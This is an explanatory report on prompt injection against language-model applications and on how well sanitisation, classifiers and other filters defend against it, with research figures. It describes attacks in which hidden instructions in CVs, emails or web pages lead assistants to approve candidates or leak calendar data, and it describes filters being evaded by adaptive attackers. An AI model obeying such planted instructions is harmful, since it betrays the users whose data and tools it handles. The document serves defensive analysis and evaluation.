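# Whether sanitising untrusted input removes the risk of prompt injection, and how reviewers can tell

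## What prompt injection is and what a control against it must do

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads text and writes text in reply. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model should treat as data, such as a web page or a job application, and the model follows them. The damage depends on what the software lets the model do. A chatbot may give a false summary, while an assistant with access to a mailbox may forward private messages to a stranger.

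Many organisations that run software built on language models say they deal with prompt injection by sanitising untrusted input. Untrusted input is any content reaching the model that an outsider could have written or altered. Sanitisation means changing that content before the model reads it, so that nothing in it can act as an instruction. Whether sanitisation can achieve this, and how an auditor, customer or regulator could tell, depends first on how an application puts a prompt together.

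### How instructions and data end up in one prompt

A prompt is the text that a model receives. The application's developer writes part of it in advance, the user may add a request, and the software then adds whatever else the task needs. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a system for recruiters. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and the application places each candidate's CV after that instruction. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the system to approve the application for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

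*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses nearly the same case. It treats the prompt as trusted because the system's designer wrote it, and the data as untrusted because it comes from outside, as a retrieved document, a tool result or the code of a web page. This division is clear enough in a design document, but it has no firm counterpart in what the model processes.

Software converts the joined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then predicts the most likely next token from all the tokens so far, and repeats this until the reply is complete. David C traces prompt injection to this process, because the model only predicts the next token and has no separate categories for data and instructions. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) likewise attributes many of the weaknesses of these applications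 to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

A chat model usually receives its input with role labels that mark some text as coming from the developer (the "system" role), some from the user and some from a tool. These labels are sequences of special tokens in the same run of tokens as everything else, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents how the sequences differ from one model family to another. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, drew the practical conclusion at a conference in June 2026 that no reliable mechanism enforces a privilege boundary between the developer's text, the user's question and the content an application retrieves (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

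Models can misjudge where pasted text ends even when nobody is attacking. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) built 300 editing tasks in which a user asks for an edit, pastes a text and then types a casual remark underneath, such as one about having slept badly. They measured how often the remark appeared in the edited text. With only a line break between the paste and the remark, the rate ranged from 7.7% to 66.7% across 20 models. An extra blank line did not significantly lower the rate in any model. Explicit markers around the paste lowered it in 19 of the 20; Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 19.0% to 2.0% and GPT-5.6-sol from 32.0% to 11.7%. When the models were also told to leave out anything outside the markers, the rate fell to zero in all three frontier models tested, but one smaller model stayed at 12.0%.

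The remarks in that experiment contained no requests, so it measures confusion about where text came from, not obedience to an attacker. It suggests that a model infers the boundary from cues and that better cues help a good deal. But attackers can also supply cues. Panthi and colleagues cite earlier work in which text that imitated a label of authority passed as a control signal.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

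NIST separates the attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's user, who types instructions that the application adds to the developer's more trusted ones. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who may never use the application but places the text in content that the model will read later. The CV is an indirect case because the recruiter is the user and the candidate has only supplied a file. NIST adds that the user is the victim in many indirect attacks.

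Jailbreaking, by contrast, is a user's attempt to get past the restrictions on what a model will produce, for example to obtain dangerous information that its developer trained it to refuse. Simon Willison, the software developer who proposed the name "prompt injection", objected in March 2024 to people using the two terms interchangeably. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if it involves joining trusted and untrusted text (Willison, 2024).

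The term "prompt injection" has no settled definition. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, jailbreaking is classed as a form of prompt injection in two widely used threat catalogues, MITRE ATLAS and the 2025 risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. But OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for cases in which a third party misleads the model. "Prompt injection protection" on a product page could therefore mean protection against jailbreaking, third-party attacks or both, and good results against jailbreaks would give a recruiter little evidence of how the product handles hidden text in CVs.

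The indirect case matters most for a claim about sanitising, because an application can try to strip instructions out of a CV or an incoming email. It cannot do the same to its user's request, because its purpose is to carry out the user's instructions.

### Early history and present standing

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, abandoned a translation task because the text it was translating told it to do something else. A longer prompt that warned the model about such tricks also failed. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the joining of trusted and untrusted text. Within the week, strangers were making a recruitment company's Twitter bot post absurd messages. These were all direct injections. In February 2023,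 Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that text on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer the Bing chat assistant when it read the page. They also described attacks through email, including messages that an assistant might forward to further victims. Input filters already existed, but Greshake and colleagues thought them "likely brittle", and some systems did not apply them to retrieved content.

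OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first in the current edition of its list of risks for language model applications, published in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the next two as the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The ranking relies heavily on practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten if OWASP went by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have mostly not tried yet or victims have not noticed. The ranking is a reason to take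 the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

OWASP keeps a separate list for agents, which are systems that use a model's output to choose and carry out actions. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists hidden prompts under its first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", and gives the example of a workplace assistant that leaked data. Fogel also sees the danger shifting from bad answers to real actions. When OWASP (2026) promoted the new list in September, its founder, Steve Wilson, advised security teams to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled.

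### From an email to a harm

Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email, view her calendar and send mail. A stranger emails her about a parcel and, below the ordinary text, adds a line asking the assistant to send her lunch appointments to an outside address. A control can act at four places between the email's arrival and the leak of her appointments: on the input, in the model, on the action and in the record.

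In the morning she asks for a summary of her new mail. The application fetches the messages, including the stranger's, and combines them with the developer's instructions and her request. Input controls such as sanitisation act at this point. A filter might block the whole message or remove the suspicious line, and the application might wrap the remaining text in markers that label it as data. Sanitisation has to work on the text alone, before anyone knows how the model will respond to it.

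The model then reads everything together. If it treats the stranger's line as part of an email, the summary mentions a parcel and nothing else happens. Controls in the model are meant to make this the usual outcome, mainly through training. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions, and NIST lists training methods that teach a model to follow a hierarchy of trust.

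If the training fails, the model still cannot send an email by itself. It produces text that names a tool and the details to use, and ordinary software reads this text and runs the tool. A control on the action sits between the model's text and the tool. The software might refuse to write to unfamiliar addresses, or it might ask the owner first, as OpenAI says its agents often do before sending an email. Asking the owner works only as well as she pays attention to the question. NIST also describes agents as working in a loop, in which the result of one tool goes back to the model as part of the next prompt. A single message can therefore influence several later steps, and each new page or file that the agent opens is more untrusted input.

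If the email goes out, the stranger has her appointments and no control can get them back, but there can still be a record of what happened. David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input, output and tool use. Attackers will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, so failed tool calls can give early warning. Someone outside the team can also use the log to check what the filter let through.

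### What a control has to achieve

A control is a measure an organisation relies on to keep a stated risk within limits. "We sanitise all input" describes an activity without stating a risk or a limit. A testable claim for the email assistant would be closer to "no more than a given share of outsiders' attempts will cause the assistant to send mail its owner did not ask for."

| Term | Meaning | Example |
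|---|---|---|
| Control | A measure an organisation relies on to keep a stated risk within limits | A mail filter that should stop outsiders from triggering outgoing messages |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal | The assistant gives away the calendar in response to 3 of 100 test emails: 3% of attacks |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless inputs that a detector (a filter that labels input as safe or as an injection) wrongly flags | The detector flags 20 of 1,000 ordinary emails: 2% |
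| Static test | A test that uses a fixed set of known attacks | The tester sends the same 100 emails to every version of the filter |
| Adaptive attacker | An attacker who changes the attack in response to the particular defence | The filter blocks the stranger's email, so the stranger rewords it |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once the controls are in place | A reworded email may still get through and the assistant may still act on it |

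An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of attacks or of scenarios. Suppose a tester invents ten scenarios, writes ten emails for each, and finds that exactly one email per scenario works. The success rate is then 10% of attacks and 100% of scenarios. Both figures are correct, so a supplier could publish only the 10% without lying, but the 100% better reflects the risk from an attacker who can send ten emails.

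Reviewers also need the false positive rate, because a filter that blocked every email would stop every attack. Ordinary mail is full of requests ("please send me the invoice by Friday") that closely resemble instructions to an assistant. In an office that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day, a 2% rate means 200 are wrongly flagged, and someone will soon want to loosen the filter.

A static test can be very misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by fourteen researchers, reports that PIGuard, one of the filters it examined, let through 0% of attacks in a static test and 71% when an automated attacker could adapt (cited in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*).

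The risk that remains after filtering depends as much on the rest of the system as on the filter. If the model can only write summaries for its owner, an injection that gets past the filter produces a bad summary. If the model can call tools, David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He suggests that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

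## What sanitising means in ordinary software and what carries over to language models

Since the 1990s, programmers have had to put strangers' text into database queries and web pages, and they have found several ways to reduce the risk of doing so. People often call all of them "sanitising", although only one removes the risk whatever the stranger writes. Because the word sometimes refers to that method in ordinary software, an organisation that says it sanitises its model's input can sound as if it has solved prompt injection.

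### Four ways to handle a stranger's text

Suppose a shop looks up customers by surname. Its software takes the name that someone types and places it in a query written in SQL, the language that most databases use. For a customer called O'Brien, simply joining the two texts gives:

```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

In SQL, apostrophes mark where a value begins and ends. The database therefore reads the surname as "O" and tries to read the rest as part of the command. The rest isn't valid SQL, so the query fails. In an SQL injection attack, someone types valid SQL after the apostrophe, and the database might run it.

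Validation checks input against a rule and rejects anything that breaks it. A rule that surnames may contain only letters would block SQL, but also the name O'Brien. Stripping deletes the troublesome characters, so the shop searches for "OBrien" and finds nobody. Escaping rewrites those characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text. In SQL, the programmer doubles the apostrophe, and `'O''Brien'` finds the right customer. This works because SQL has a published grammar that defines exactly which characters can end a value. But programmers must remember to escape every input, and to do it correctly for the database in use.

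A parameterised query avoids joining the texts at all:

```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
```

In a parameterised query, the software sends the database a command with a placeholder for the customer's surname. The database works out the command's structure, which is to look in one table, compare one column with one value and return the phone number. The software sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames it holds. If someone enters a line of valid SQL as a surname, the database looks for a customer with that surname and finds none, so nobody has to predict what people might type. The query stops the surname from becoming a command but does not check whether it is true.

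SQL injection took a long time to fade, even though a complete fix was available. David C says it peaked around 2010, more than a decade after it was first described, and that years of breaches led to the better defaults that make it rare in websites today.

Other old vulnerabilities followed a similar course. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare SQL injection with buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program, and with cross-site scripting, in which a stranger's text runs as code on a web page. Engineers dealt with buffer overflows through bounds checks and memory that cannot run as code, and with cross-site scripting mainly by encoding text before the page displays it. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that "detection lost and structure won". But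 encoding is a form of escaping, so changing the input did work for web pages. It worked because browsers, like databases, follow a grammar.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

The argument against expecting the same from a language model runs as follows:

1. Complete sanitisation needs a formal boundary between data and instructions, such as SQL's grammar provides.
2. A language model has no such boundary, because all it does is predict the next token from the text so far.
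3. A filter can therefore only look for text that resembles an instruction, and no list of such text is complete.

David C makes essentially this case in a post for the NCSC. Once a programmer switches to parameterised queries, the database can never treat the input as an instruction. Language models have no such separation between data and instructions. David C describes detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions and marking the data as attempts to impose one, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

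David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. The email assistant from the previous section is an example, because it can open the owner's calendar and the stranger cannot. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whether the person behind each request is allowed to have what they ask for. A language model cannot reliably tell whose request it is carrying out, so David C thinks developers can only make the confusion less likely and less harmful.

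The same reasoning counts against deny-lists, which block input containing known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in infinitely many ways and the model may understand all of them. David C also advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

David C presents all this as a judgement, with phrases such as "very possible" and "a good chance". Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove it in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They start from the premise that a model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives the same token the same embedding whether it came from the developer or a stranger. Depending on the tokeniser, 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also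 appeared in ordinary users' messages.

Later layers of the model add context, which helps to tell the sources apart. Pant and colleagues use a standard formula for how well anyone could do this. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the source from the model's internal representation is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two kinds of text look identical inside the model to 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible guess is wrong 5% of the time. The proof then adds that untrusted text has to influence the output, since a model that ignored an email could not summarise it, and that training can cover only some of the endless ways to write the same message. It follows that training cannot guarantee the right behaviour for all of them.

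Pant and colleagues' result is narrower than a proof that prompt injection is unstoppable. It assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's later layers, which they support with measurements on one small model but do not prove. Under that assumption, they show that a model cannot be guaranteed to make the same decisions about refusing or using tools when the same message arrives in a different encoding. This kind of consistency would not make a model safe, since a model that obeyed every stranger in every encoding would also have it. The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that attacks succeed. When Pant and colleagues tried five known techniques on two small models, neither model complied.

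Narisetty and colleagues say that defences inside the model or on its input offer "no guarantee", but expressly do not claim that these defences always fail. A reviewer should apply the same distinction to an organisation's claims, because "our filter blocks most attacks" may be true when "our filter neutralises prompt injection" is not.

### A filter would have to know what is true

A deny-list misses attacks whose wording it does not recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that even a filter that understands language very well would struggle, because the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the methods fraudsters use to persuade people. Sorting input into malicious and ordinary text then becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI reports that one such attack on ChatGPT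 worked 50% of the time in testing.

An email might ask a company's assistant to send the March sales figures to its accountant at a new address. The request is routine if the accountant has just changed firms, but an attack if a fraudster wrote it. The wording could be identical in both cases, so no filter that sees only the text could pass one email and block the other. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the accountant has moved. Software can sometimes check such facts, for example by comparing the address with a list of contacts, but doing so goes beyond sanitising the text.

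OpenAI says filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind, though it gives no detection rates. The argument holds whatever the rate, because even a better classifier that learns new wordings cannot find a fact in an email that does not contain it.

A filter could avoid having to tell honest requests from dishonest ones by removing them all. But the assistant could then no longer tell its owner what the accountant wanted, so sanitising can work only for jobs where that loss is acceptable.

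### Does training create a boundary or a tendency?

Although a model only predicts the next token, training changes which tokens are likely, so it could in principle make the model very unlikely to obey a stranger's email. AI companies put a lot of effort into this. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduces a dataset for training models to prioritise the most trusted instructions.

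According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), much ordinary training data also consists of conversations with role labels, in which the model almost always does what the system message asks. Merely by picking up this pattern, a model will learn to trust system and user text more than the output of tools. As a result, if an application mistakenly puts a privileged label on a stranger's text, the model gives that text more influence.

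Training teaches a model to favour some text over other text, but this preference may not amount to a boundary. A database treats a parameter as a value whatever it contains. If training had produced a similar boundary, a model would treat text according to its label, regardless of how the text sounded.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped passages of web text in five different role labels, one at a time, including those for the user, a tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

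The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct labels, and 83% with all labels removed. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, because their style affected the score more than the label did.

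Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. A probe needs access to a model's internals, so the result may not hold for closed commercial models. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations of proprietary models in which the trained hierarchy was also brittle.

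This evidence suggests that training gives a model a tendency to ignore injected instructions. That tendency may be strong, and it may be enough for a summary that nobody relies on heavily. But it protects less well than a parameterised query when an attacker can keep trying, because the query blocks every attempt. If a model wrongly obeyed 1% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

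A small part of sanitising text for a language model resembles escaping. The special tokens that mark roles form a short, fixed list, so an application can remove them from untrusted text or turn them into ordinary characters. It should do so because outsiders can otherwise forge them, as Pant and colleagues point out. But the gardening conversation suggests that this removes little of the risk, since the model's reasoning still registered as reasoning without any labels.

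Researchers are also trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into language models. *ASIDE* (2025) gives a token one embedding when it belongs to an instruction and another when it belongs to data. Pant and colleagues count this as a real separation that their proof does not cover. The embeddings reliably mark which text is data, but the model still has to learn not to follow instructions in that text, whereas a database never executes a parameter as a command.

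*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests that language models could one day support something like the "t-strings" introduced in Python 3.14. A t-string keeps a template separate from the values inserted into it, so that software can treat the values safely before joining them. Language models have no standard for this yet, and wrapping untrusted text to look like a tool's output did not prove reliable.

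### Where sanitising can be nearly complete

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, states precisely what a sanitiser would have to achieve. The work consists of computer-checked proofs about agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. Its condition for a sanitiser is

parse(σ(v)) = ⊥ for every input v

Here v is the stranger's text, σ is the sanitiser, "parse" is whatever method the model uses to pick instructions out of text, and ⊥ means it finds none. If the condition holds, the agent takes exactly the steps it would take if it never obeyed untrusted text.

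The condition concerns the model as well as the sanitiser, because no sanitiser would work with a model that treated all its input as instructions. Dongol therefore says that a trusted sanitiser "moves this assumption rather than removing it". An organisation still has to show that the condition holds for its own system. Dongol gives two ways to satisfy it. The organisation can pass on only values of a fixed form, or it can rely, "without proof", on a model trained to ignore instructions in data.

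Passing on only fixed values works if the application can do its job with a number, a date or a choice from a list, and doesn't need the original wording. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters, using one model to read the untrusted text and another to choose actions. The reading model could pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and options from a list that the developer had approved, so an attacker who fooled it still could not get a sentence through to the other model.

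| Task | What replaced the untrusted text | Tasks completed, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% (of products the agent chose when not under attack) |
| Arranging meetings | A list of fixed time slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% (of email threads) |
| Fixing software bugs | Categories, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% (of runs) |

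The zeros follow from the design, and the tests only confirm them. The shopping agent's task depended on how much reviewers liked a product and the scheduling agent's on when someone was free, so neither did worse without seeing the text. But people who report bugs explain in words what went wrong and what they expected, and the bug-fixing agent fixed about a third fewer bugs when it got numbers and categories instead of that explanation.

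Jacob and colleagues limited the length of lists because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, applied the same idea to agents that use websites, and added dates to the permitted types. Their software hides reviews, comments and other outsiders' content behind placeholders. If the agent needs something from a hidden passage, it asks a separate model, which must answer in a permitted type. None of the strengthened attacks in their tests succeeded. On the code-hosting site GitLab, the agent could still do most tasks, but it could not say, for example, what new feature a user was requesting, because the answer is free text. When the researchers let the agent receive free text that the user had approved, it performed as well as an unprotected one, but its safety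 then depended on the user not approving anything malicious.

The values can also be wrong. An attacker might get the separate model to report that an issue is critical when it isn't, or lead the agent to choose the wrong item from a list. Nikolić and colleagues treat this as a known limit of the method and suggest further checks on important actions. The shop's parameterised query had the same limit, since it kept the surname from becoming a command but could not check whether the clerk had typed the right one.

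Code comments fall somewhere in between. A program runs the same without them, but they help people and models understand it. In *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), a separate model deleted the comments it could not verify against the code before an automated security review. Fewer than 3% of attacks got past this filter on each of four review systems, but the attacks had not been adapted to it.

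### One form, two fields

For example, a retailer's complaint form has two fields, one for the date of purchase and one labelled "What went wrong?" A language model reads each completed form, sends it to the right department and drafts a reply.

The date field is easy to make safe. Ordinary software tries to read the entry as a calendar date, asks the customer to correct anything else, and writes the result in a standard format, so the model receives only something like "2026-11-14". The retailer loses nothing, because it wanted only a date. The customer may have given a false date to stay within the guarantee period, but the retailer can check it against the order record. The protection comes from the conversion, so if the developer labels the field "date" but passes the customer's text straight to the model, an outsider can write anything there.

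A customer writes in the complaint field: "The kettle leaked on the second day. Please refund the delivery charge and send the replacement to my work address."

Validation can limit the length and the permitted characters, but this message is ordinary English, as is most prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that valid input can still carry an attacker's instructions. Escaping can deal with the special tokens that mark roles, but the message contains none, and doubling a character would not turn a request into information. Stripping could delete the second sentence because it asks for something, but that sentence is the reason the customer filled in the form.

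The retailer could copy the method of Jacob and colleagues and reduce the message to a fixed choice: late, damaged, wrong item or other. "Damaged" is enough to send the complaint to the right department without the text. But a sensible reply has to mention the kettle, the delivery charge and the new address, which that label leaves out. The retailer could add fields for some of these details, but it would still need the free-text field for problems nobody foresaw, which customers will always have.

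The retailer can therefore sanitise both fields if the model only routes complaints and an employee reads the message before replying. If the model also writes the replies, it has to read what the customer wrote, including the requests. The claim "We sanitise all form input" would then be true of the date field, but for the complaint it could mean only that a filter has checked for suspicious text and may have missed some.

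## How input filters find and remove injected instructions

If a retailer's model has to read customers' own words, the retailer can only search those words for an injection and act on what it finds. Some filters, called detectors, label the whole input, and the application blocks or flags anything labelled as an injection. Others, called removers, cut out the suspected injection and pass on the rest. Either kind can miss an attack or mistake harmless text for one. The results below all come from attacks that did not change in response to the filter. Several of these filters did much worse once attackers adapted.

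### Rules that match wording

The simplest detector is a deny-list of phrases and patterns. An odd spelling can get past an exact comparison, so some filters first normalise the text (convert it to a standard form), for example by deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones.

Rules are fast and let a reviewer see exactly why a prompt matched, but they miss most attacks. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested the rules in two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff. Vigil's rules, which use a format developed for recognising malware called YARA, caught 24.8% of malicious prompts, and Rebuff's caught 33%.

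Developers can run rules before stronger checks. *Palisade* (2024) describes a filter that normalises each prompt and then applies rules, a small trained classifier and a language model in turn. The combination missed substantially fewer attacks. But if any layer can block a prompt, the false alarms add up. Three layers that each wrongly flag a different 1% of harmless messages would together flag 3%.

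### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns from examples instead of a written list. Its developers collect texts labelled harmless or malicious and train a small language model to reproduce the labels. The classifier scores each new text, and the application treats any text that scores above a chosen threshold as an attack. Google's Model Armor is a commercial screening service of this type, and other companies publish classifiers that anyone can download.

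One of these is Meta's PromptGuard. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta built it from a model with 86 million parameters, far fewer than a chat model has, and gave it separate labels for jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that, in manual tests, PromptGuard classified harmless inputs such as "hello!" as injections. PromptGuard's developers said that its "jailbreak" label was closer to the usual definition of prompt injection, so a customer who relied on the names alone would have monitored the wrong label.

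Classifiers can also mistake harmless inputs for attacks because of the words they contain. Many known attacks contain the word "ignore", so a classifier can do well in training by flagging any input with that word. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that a classifier from the company Protect AI flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. To measure the problem, they looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. They then tested several filters on these sentences, on other harmless inputs and on attacks from two existing collections.

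| Filter | Harmless sentences with trigger words: correctly passed | Other harmless inputs: correctly passed | Attacks: caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge each input | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, but only because it flagged nearly every input. Its confusing labels may partly explain why it flagged so many. Protect AI's classifier passed most ordinary inputs but missed half the attacks. A supplier could make PromptGuard look good by publishing only the share of attacks caught, or Protect AI's classifier look good by publishing only the share of ordinary inputs passed.

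PIGuard, first called InjecGuard, is Li and Liu's filter. They trained it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 injections. To find words that triggered false alarms, they tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately, since no single token can be an attack. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the tokens it flagged, added them to the training data and restarted the training. The share of harmless sentences containing trigger words that it correctly passed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it caught slightly more attacks. It needs about 15 milliseconds per input, while GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds. However, PIGuard still wrongly flagged 14.3% of the ordinary harmless inputs.

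An organisation can reduce missed attacks at the expense of more false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the classifier's threshold. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, a new threshold raised the share of attacks one scanner caught from 63.8% to 86.8%, with slightly more false alarms. Two companies that use the same classifier can therefore have quite different protection.

### A task that an injection should interrupt

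Another type of detector ignores the wording and tests what the text does to a model. It gives a language model a trivial job with a known answer, adds the untrusted text, and checks whether the model still does the job. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, use the job of repeating a secret key, a random string of seven characters, while ignoring whatever follows. If the key is missing from the model's output, the detector concludes that the model followed an instruction in the text instead. It flags a text x when

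k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

where k is the key, s is the instruction to repeat it, g is the detecting model and ‖ joins two texts.

An ordinary model makes a mediocre detector because it sometimes repeats the key despite an injection. Liu and colleagues therefore trained DataSentinel's model, a version of Mistral-7B, to be more easily disrupted by injections. They alternated between using a program to find injections that would mislead the application's main model without stopping the detecting model from repeating the key, and adjusting the detecting model so that it failed to repeat the key on those injections but repeated it on clean text. The application uses the detecting model only to check for the key, so this added vulnerability does no harm there.

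Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarising. Each task served both as the application's real job and as the job an attacker wanted done instead. They used nine kinds of attack to create 35,700 texts with injections. DataSentinel missed almost none of the injections from several kinds of attack and at most 7% from the others, and it wrongly flagged close to 0% of clean texts.

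The method can miss attacks that make the model do its original task wrongly. A spam message can get a spam filter to classify it as a genuine receipt without giving the model a new task, so the model may well repeat the key. Liu and colleagues found DataSentinel less effective in such cases.

### Asking a language model to cut the injection

When a detector flags a document, the application loses content it needed. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that avoids this by removing only the injected text. The filter asks an ordinary language model whether the input contains an injection and, if it does, has the model copy it out. Software then finds the copied text in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, deletes it and sends the rest to the agent. The method needs no training, and the filtering model can be the same one that runs the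 agent.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office agents. It combines users' tasks with attackers' goals in 629 scenarios. They tried four standard attacks and counted a success if any of the four worked, which is stricter than averaging them. With GPT-4.1 running the agent, the attack success rate was 54.5% without a filter and 0% with GPT-4.1 as the filter. The filter missed 0.13% of the contaminated inputs and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. Under attack, the agent also completed more of its users' tasks with the filter (72.0%) than without it (64.3%), because it had fewer distractions.

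These results depend heavily on the filtering model. GPT-3.5 did not recognise the term "prompt injection" and missed 60.2% of the contaminated inputs. After the researchers added a definition, it missed 15.7%, but its false alarms rose from almost none to 11.2%. The smallest Qwen3 model they tried wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean inputs, and when they let it reason first, it missed 75.7% of attacks instead. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, made almost no mistakes. A description of a control that uses PromptArmor is therefore incomplete unless it names the model and the prompt.

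Another remover did about as well on the same benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that its sanitiser for tool results missed 0.47% of attacks and flagged nothing harmless. The paper's full title includes the question of whether the field needs "Stronger Benchmarks", and near-perfect scores from two fairly simple filters are a reason to take that question seriously.

### Removing what draws the model's attention

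PISanitizer finds injections by provoking them. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, describe an application with a target instruction Iₜ, such as a question to answer, and a target context Cₜ, such as a long report that contains the answer. The application's main model, g, produces the output

Y = g(Iₜ ⊕ Cₜ)

where ⊕ joins the two texts. If someone has hidden an instruction in Cₜ, then Y may be what the attacker wanted. PISanitizer cleans Cₜ before g reads it, in these steps:

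1. It gives Cₜ to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without Iₜ. It tells the small model to do anything the context says and lets it generate a single token.
2. It reads the small model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each token of the context when it produces the new one. For each token, it averages the weights within every layer of the model and keeps the highest average.
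3. It smooths these scores along the text and joins nearby peaks into passages, because an instruction usually takes up several tokens in a row.
4. It deletes the passage with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. It then starts again, up to five times, in case there are more injections.

The design makes injected instructions hard for attackers to hide, because an instruction compelling enough to take over the main model also draws the small model's attention.

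Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on research papers, government reports, news, code and encyclopaedia articles, mostly between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens long. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on 27% to 100% of the test documents, depending on the attack and the type of document. With PISanitizer, they succeeded on 0% to 4%. Cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds on average on a powerful graphics processor, compared with about 9.6 seconds to produce an answer without any defence.

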